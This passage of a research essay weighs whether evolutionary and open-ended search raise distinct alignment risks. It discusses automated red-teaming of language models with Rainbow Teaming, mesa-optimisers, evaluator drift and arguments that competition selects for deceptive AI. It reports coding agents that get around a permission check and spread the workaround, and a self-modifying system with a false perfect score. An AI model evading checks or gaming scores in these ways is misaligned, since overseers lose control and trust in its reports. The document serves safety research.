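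After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models are old now, but the two Llama models were among the safest that anyone could download at the time. At least 90% of the prompts worked against larger versions of Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe. In a check on 100 prompts and answers, it agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (83%).

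The 92% success rate is the share of the grid that the program can fill with working attacks, not the share of all attacks that get through. The program tries about 20 prompts for every cell and keeps the best. The result is still poor for the models, because an attacker could select prompts in the same way, and the program only needs to send prompts and read the answers.

Two control experiments show that the grid helps the search. In one, the program wrote every prompt from scratch instead of changing an earlier one. In the other, it changed prompts only within their own cells. Both found fewer working attacks than the full method, so a prompt that works for one kind of harm is evidently a useful starting point for another. POET's walkers benefited similarly from moving between courses.

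Samvelyan and colleagues used the prompts to fix models' faults as well as to find them. Fine-tuning on the prompts made the models safer without reducing their general ability or helpfulness. The fine-tuned models also resisted new attacks better, including those from another round of Rainbow Teaming.

The main limit is that people choose the categories. The program can find an unexpected prompt for a listed kind of harm, but it will not systematically explore a kind that nobody listed. Automated Capability Discovery, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune presented at a workshop in 2025, relaxes this limit by having one language model invent tasks to find out what another model, or a copy of itself, can and cannot do. Its results depend on how well the first model can invent revealing tasks and judge the answers, and that model may overlook in others what it overlooks in itself.

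These tools support Clune's claim that open-ended search can help safety, but they are a weak reason to build self-improving AI. Rainbow Teaming ran on ordinary language models whose weights stayed fixed during the search, so developers can have its benefits without building a system that improves itself. Sheth and colleagues respond to a general version of this argument without mentioning Clune's statement. They agree that open-ended methods can make models more robust, but point out that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. They want red teaming to cover a whole open-ended process as it develops, which is harder than attacking one finished model.

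### Which ideas others took up

Using diversity search for testing is the idea that has been developed furthest. Rainbow Teaming tested language models in much the same way that Lehman had proposed testing robots. It may not have come from Lehman's paper, since both build on earlier quality-diversity research, including 2015 work on images that fooled a neural network.

Lehman's other main remedy was to have people make choices during evolution. People were too slow, so Rainbow Teaming uses a language model as its judge, and OMNI uses one to decide which tasks are interesting. This avoids human fatigue, but errors in the model's judgement can steer the search. Samvelyan and colleagues reduced this risk by using comparisons but could not remove it.

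Sheth and colleagues took the tension between creativity and control from Ecoffet and colleagues and made it one of the seven risks they list. The experiments that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed have had less influence. In 2020 they asked for standard tests of safety in open-ended search, and six years later Sheth and colleagues were still calling for researchers to develop such tests. Without them, the claim that open-ended systems are harder to control rests mostly on argument and analogy.

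Clune's question about whether simulated agents might suffer during the search has received the least attention. Sheth and colleagues do not include it in their list of seven risks. In his 2026 statement, Clune discusses suffering only as something that superintelligence could relieve in people.

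## Whether evolutionary search raises distinct alignment concerns

Lehman left open whether evolutionary search raises safety problems of its own. There are five main arguments that it does. For each one, we need to check whether the problem would be just as bad if the developer had used gradients.

### Goals that differ from the score

A search that selects networks by their behaviour has no direct control over the reasons for that behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search through options.

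A training program is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the network it finds also runs a search, for example by comparing plans, there are two optimisers. The training program is the base optimiser, and the network is a *mesa-optimiser*. The base objective is the score by which the program chooses networks, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to choose its actions. In symbols,

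θ\* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the behaviour of a network with weights θ, E is an average, and "argmax" means the choice with the highest value. The training program scores only behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish between two networks that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score, and they behave differently only when the doors are blue.

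This argument does not depend on how the program finds θ. Hubinger and colleagues allow the base objective to be "simply some fitness function", and they count both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as forms of local search. Under either method, a capable network that understood its situation might also behave well to influence its own training.

The kind of task may matter more than the method. Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimisation to spend on N situations, each of which needs different behaviour. It can tune the network separately for each situation, or build a search inside the network that works on whatever situation comes up. If an internal search of strength x costs 10x units, each situation gets

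(1,000 − 10x)/N + x

With five situations, no internal search gives 200 units and a search of strength 50 gives 150. With 100 situations, no search gives 10 and the same search gives 55. The numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model, but it shows why varied tasks could favour mesa-optimisers. Each POET walker trained on one course at a time, so an internal search would have helped it little. An AI-generating algorithm would search for agents that cope with many environments. By the same reasoning, though, a language model trained by gradients on a huge variety of text is also a likely place for a mesa-optimiser.

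Hubinger and colleagues suggest one difference between biological evolution and deep learning. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. This *information funnel* favours compact designs, and a search procedure can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Backpropagation, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues lack this funnel because they act directly on the weights. HyperNEAT has one, since a few of its genes describe millions of connections. If the hypothesis is right, HyperNEAT would be somewhat more likely than gradient training to produce a mesa-optimiser, but this is an inference that no experiment appears to have tested.

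The search method could also affect which networks can be reached. A planning procedure may be useless until most of its parts exist, so a search that depends on steady improvement could miss it. Recombination or large noise could make such a procedure easier or harder to reach, and it is unclear which would happen more often.

### Changes that no derivative can explain

Evolutionary selection can shape network wiring, agents' bodies, mutation rates and computer code, none of which has an ordinary gradient, so an inspector may have to look beyond the weights for the cause of a behaviour.

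The derivatives computed by backpropagation also let a developer calculate how strongly one training example pushed the network towards a particular answer. The single score that evolutionary search assigns to a whole trial does not provide this breakdown.

Losing derivatives is a smaller concern for language models than for evolved wiring and code. A language model fine-tuned with an evolution strategy still has derivatives, even though its training did not use them, so a developer can inspect the finished model with the same gradient-based tools as any other. The training record is also unusually small. With 30 noisy copies per step, a 300-step run can be recorded as 9,000 seeds and 9,000 scores. A developer who also has the original model and the settings could in principle rebuild the model at every step and find out when a behaviour appeared.

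For code, a recorded lineage can partly make up for it, as it did when researchers traced the Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score to a single edit. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe two coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One keeps nothing from the experience, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score, and passes the skill on. Deleting the original skill may not help by then, because later workflows and models may have absorbed it, so the record has to cover them too.

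However, a shared fault does not prove inheritance. If ten descendants all evade the permission check, they may have developed the behavior separately because the same flawed score rewarded it. Gong and colleagues therefore want developers to test descendants independently as well as record where each change came from. Even a complete lineage shows only when a change happened and what it altered, so someone still has to work out why it raised the score.

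Evolutionary search can use any score, which could also help safety. Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting networks partly by their internal workings. An evolutionary method could do this using an inspector's yes-or-no verdict, without a derivative. But selection would then favour whatever the inspector missed, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms.

### More candidates and more accidents

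A large population seems more likely to include a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. If one candidate in 10,000 does so, a generation of 30 has a 0.3% chance of containing such a candidate, and a generation of 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Over 100 generations of 1,000, one is almost certain to appear.

But this calculation depends on the number of trials, whether or not they come from a population. A single agent that learns by gradients over 100,000 episodes also gets 100,000 chances. In the conciseness test by Qiu and colleagues, only GRPO found the exploit, even though the evolution strategy was the method that used a population.

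Populations probably matter more after an exploit has been discovered. If each of 1,000 candidates has a true quality and an independent scoring error, both normally distributed with the same spread, the top score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and on average half of that lead is error. The winner is worse than its score suggests but still very good. If each candidate instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an exploit worth more than any genuine improvement, an exploit will win 63% of the time. A genetic algorithm that copies its best scorer will keep the exploit, while an evolution strategy combines that candidate's random parameter changes with those of all the others.

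Retesting the best candidates filters out lucky scores, but not exploits that earn the same wrong score every time. These claims are inferences from simple models. No published experiment appears to have varied only the population size and measured how often the search exploited its evaluator.

Bad trials can do damage in the physical world that they can't do in a simulator. *Robot Evolution* (2021) points out that evolving robots could do serious harm with no more than an animal's intelligence, or by cooperating in large numbers as ants do. Reinforcement learning also has to try bad actions, and with either method a developer can put a barrier between the learner and anything it might damage.

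### Scores that change during the search

An inspector can read a fixed reward once and ask what it might encourage. This is harder if the search keeps changing its tasks or its scoring. Gong and colleagues describe each round of improvement as

S_(t+1) = F(S_t, Δ_t)

where S_t is the system at round t and Δ_t is the change that an evaluator J_t selects. The subscript on J matters, because the evaluator may be different in the next round.

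Suppose a language model judges candidates and slightly prefers long answers. Selection then favours long answers, and if the developer trains the next judge on the selected ones, that judge may prefer length even more. Gong and colleagues call this kind of change evaluator drift. They distinguish it from the distortion that a fixed but biased judge can cause, which is easier to find because the bias doesn't change.

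Small losses can also add up. A rule that lets a model's refusal rate fall by at most half a percentage point per update still permits a fall of 20 points over 40 updates. Testing each version only against its predecessor would miss this, so developers also need to test it against the original.

Neither problem requires mutation. Some of the systems that Gong and colleagues discuss use gradients to train a language model on its own judgements, and OMNI-EPIC also trained its agents with gradients. The concern comes from open-ended search and self-improvement, and it underlies Sheth and colleagues' warning about approving such systems in advance.

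There is still little evidence on how safety training wears away. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) hypothesizes three causes in language-model agents that modify themselves: shallow safety training, too much trust in unchecked information, and a growing focus on finishing the task. It calls for larger tests in realistic environments.

### An inner learner by design

A search can also evolve the way a system learns, as in the meta-learning pillar of Clune's proposal. Hubinger and colleagues treat this separately from mesa-optimisation because the designer intends to produce an optimiser rather than getting one by accident. The designer still has to worry about what the inner learner will pursue.

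Suppose evolution scores simulated animals by how long they survive, and also shapes the internal reward each animal learns from. If all sweet things are nutritious, animals that find sweetness rewarding will do well. When a sweet poison appears, the better learners may be the first to find and eat it, because they still find sweetness rewarding.

Evolution can favour such shortcuts because they take much less thought. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to realise that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing 20 years later, whereas a child with an innate dislike of pain can skip that reasoning.

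Gradients can also drive the outer search, as they did in Generative Teaching Networks. But backpropagating through a long period of learning takes a lot of memory and computation, while selection needs only the final result. Evolution is therefore a natural choice for systems that learn over long lifetimes, which makes this concern more relevant to it in practice. The concern still applies to gradient training, which can produce an inner learner unintentionally. For example, language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, although they were originally trained only to predict text.

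### The argument from human evolution

People who worry about the goals AI systems learn often point to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Some also predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case is misleading because evolution passed on almost nothing that people learned.

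Pope's estimate is that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Before culture, that learning disappeared at death, and evolution made only a slight change to the genes of the next generation. Culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than evolution could supply it. The human leap came from escaping this bottleneck, which ordinary AI training does not have. To recreate it, a developer would have to do three things:

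1. Build an inner optimiser whose own objective does not mention human values.
2. Give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision or intervention from the outer process.

Pope also rejects the comparison between modern people and an AI that encounters unfamiliar situations after training. People who grow up with ice cream learn to like it during their lives. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern people are the results of separate training runs in different environments, not one trained system that moved from one environment to the other.

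Steven Byrnes, who also studies AI safety, makes a related objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a human lifetime to the training run. In this comparison, evolution mostly produced the learning algorithm, which in AI is the engineers' job, and Byrnes expects people to keep doing it. Automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, because it can test them millions of times. A learning algorithm works by fairly simple principles but may take weeks to test, so a search would yield very little information from each month of computing.

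### When the search really is evolutionary

Pope and Byrnes were writing mainly about AI trained with gradients, so their objections may not hold for neuroevolution. But a method's name is a poor guide to whether they do. When an evolution strategy trains a language model, the noisy copies learn nothing during their trials and the model keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so the method lacks Pope's bottleneck, just as GRPO does. POET lacks it too, because each new course starts with a copy of a trained walker.

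An AI-generating algorithm that evolved learners from scratch would be much closer to biological evolution. Its outer search might reward only survival, each agent might learn from an evolved internal reward, and the agents might lose their knowledge at the end of each generation. Pope says that such a two-level process makes a split between human values and genetic fitness easy to predict. If so, a developer who built one should expect a similar split, and Pope's explanation supports the concern in this narrow case. Pope does not draw this conclusion, and thinks no sensible developer would choose the required design. Charlie Steiner similarly suggested in a 2023 forum discussion, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, that evolution may be a better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning.

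The computation required makes an exact repetition unlikely. At Pope's ratio, 1,000 generations of a single lineage would need more than a trillion inner updates. Clune hopes to avoid most of that computation. Fewer inner updates per generation would also make any sudden leap smaller, but would not by themselves align the inner reward with the outer score.

Byrnes's objection is about how likely this route is to succeed. He accepts that the analogy could hold if an automated search produced a system that could keep extending its knowledge by principles its programmers did not understand. Current program searches only partly fit that description. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the changes are readable by people and come from a language model with extensive programming knowledge.

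In a later essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy but argues that the worry doesn't depend on it. Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who carefully chooses humans' innate drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves. Ev returns to find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress hunger. People had kept generating ideas, selecting the useful ones and building on them, which created choices that Ev had never tested.

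Open-ended search generates, selects and accumulates by design, so Byrnes's argument fits it well. So far systems like POET have done this only in small worlds. Developers can also check on their agents far more often than Ev did. Byrnes calls this an important objection, but doubts that people will stay closely involved once AI can make discoveries by itself.

### Competition between developers

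Another argument applies evolution to the AI industry rather than to the training of a network. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition will select for selfish AI. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their predecessors. AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones, and new versions keep many of the old features. He expects companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking.

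The training algorithm makes no difference to this argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent on one agent to the growth of a single organism. In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to the choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. Those choices would still play that role if every model were trained with an evolution strategy.

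Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many obedient and gentle animals because people chose which dogs would breed. They describe today's AI, including systems that use genetic algorithms, as domesticated in this sense, since people still decide what to run, keep and release. They add that competition has not made flying more dangerous, because passengers, regulators and the cost of accidents all favour safe airlines.

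Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred fighting dogs. Breeders can also get traits they did not want, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control. They call this "going feral".

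Their reply convincingly answers the claim that competition must produce selfishness. It is weaker against hidden faults, because a breeder can reject only the faults that a test reveals. They object that an AI would already need selfish motives to hide its selfishness. But Ofria's organisms evaded a test without any motives, although they copied themselves and so were partly feral from the start.

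Biologists continued the debate in 2026, when Boudry agreed with Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought they had exaggerated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system can evolve enough to need controls. Such a test would be more useful than asking whether the system's developers used an evolutionary algorithm. A language model trained entirely by gradient descent could meet it if the model could copy and modify itself, while a genetic algorithm in a sealed simulator might not.

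### The five concerns by method

Few experiments have compared these methods directly, so most entries in the table are inferences from how the methods work. "Populations" means genetic algorithms and program searches that keep separate candidates.

| Concern | Evolution strategies | Populations | Open-ended search | Gradient training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goals differ from the score | Yes | Yes; perhaps more with HyperNEAT's indirect genes | Yes; perhaps more if one agent faces many tasks | Yes | Theory from Hubinger and colleagues; human evolution as a loose analogy |
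| Behaviour is hard to trace | Partly; the finished network still has derivatives | Yes for wiring and code, though lineages help | Yes, though records of tasks and lineages help | Partly; derivatives help but do not explain everything | Case report from the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Many trials find unsafe behaviour or exploits | Yes, but averaging dilutes a rare exploit | Yes; copying the top scorer can spread an exploit | Yes; new tasks can bring new flaws | Yes | Case reports; one small test by Qiu and colleagues favours evolution strategies; none isolates population size |
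| No fixed objective to inspect | Only if tasks or scores change | Only if tasks or scores change | Yes, for the search as a whole | Only if tasks or scores change | Mostly argument, with a few incidents |
| An inner learner by design | Only if the developer uses it for meta-learning | Only if candidates learn during their trials | Central to Clune's proposal, absent from POET | Only in meta-learning, though one can arise unplanned | Small demonstrations of meta-learning; no direct comparison of the resulting goals |
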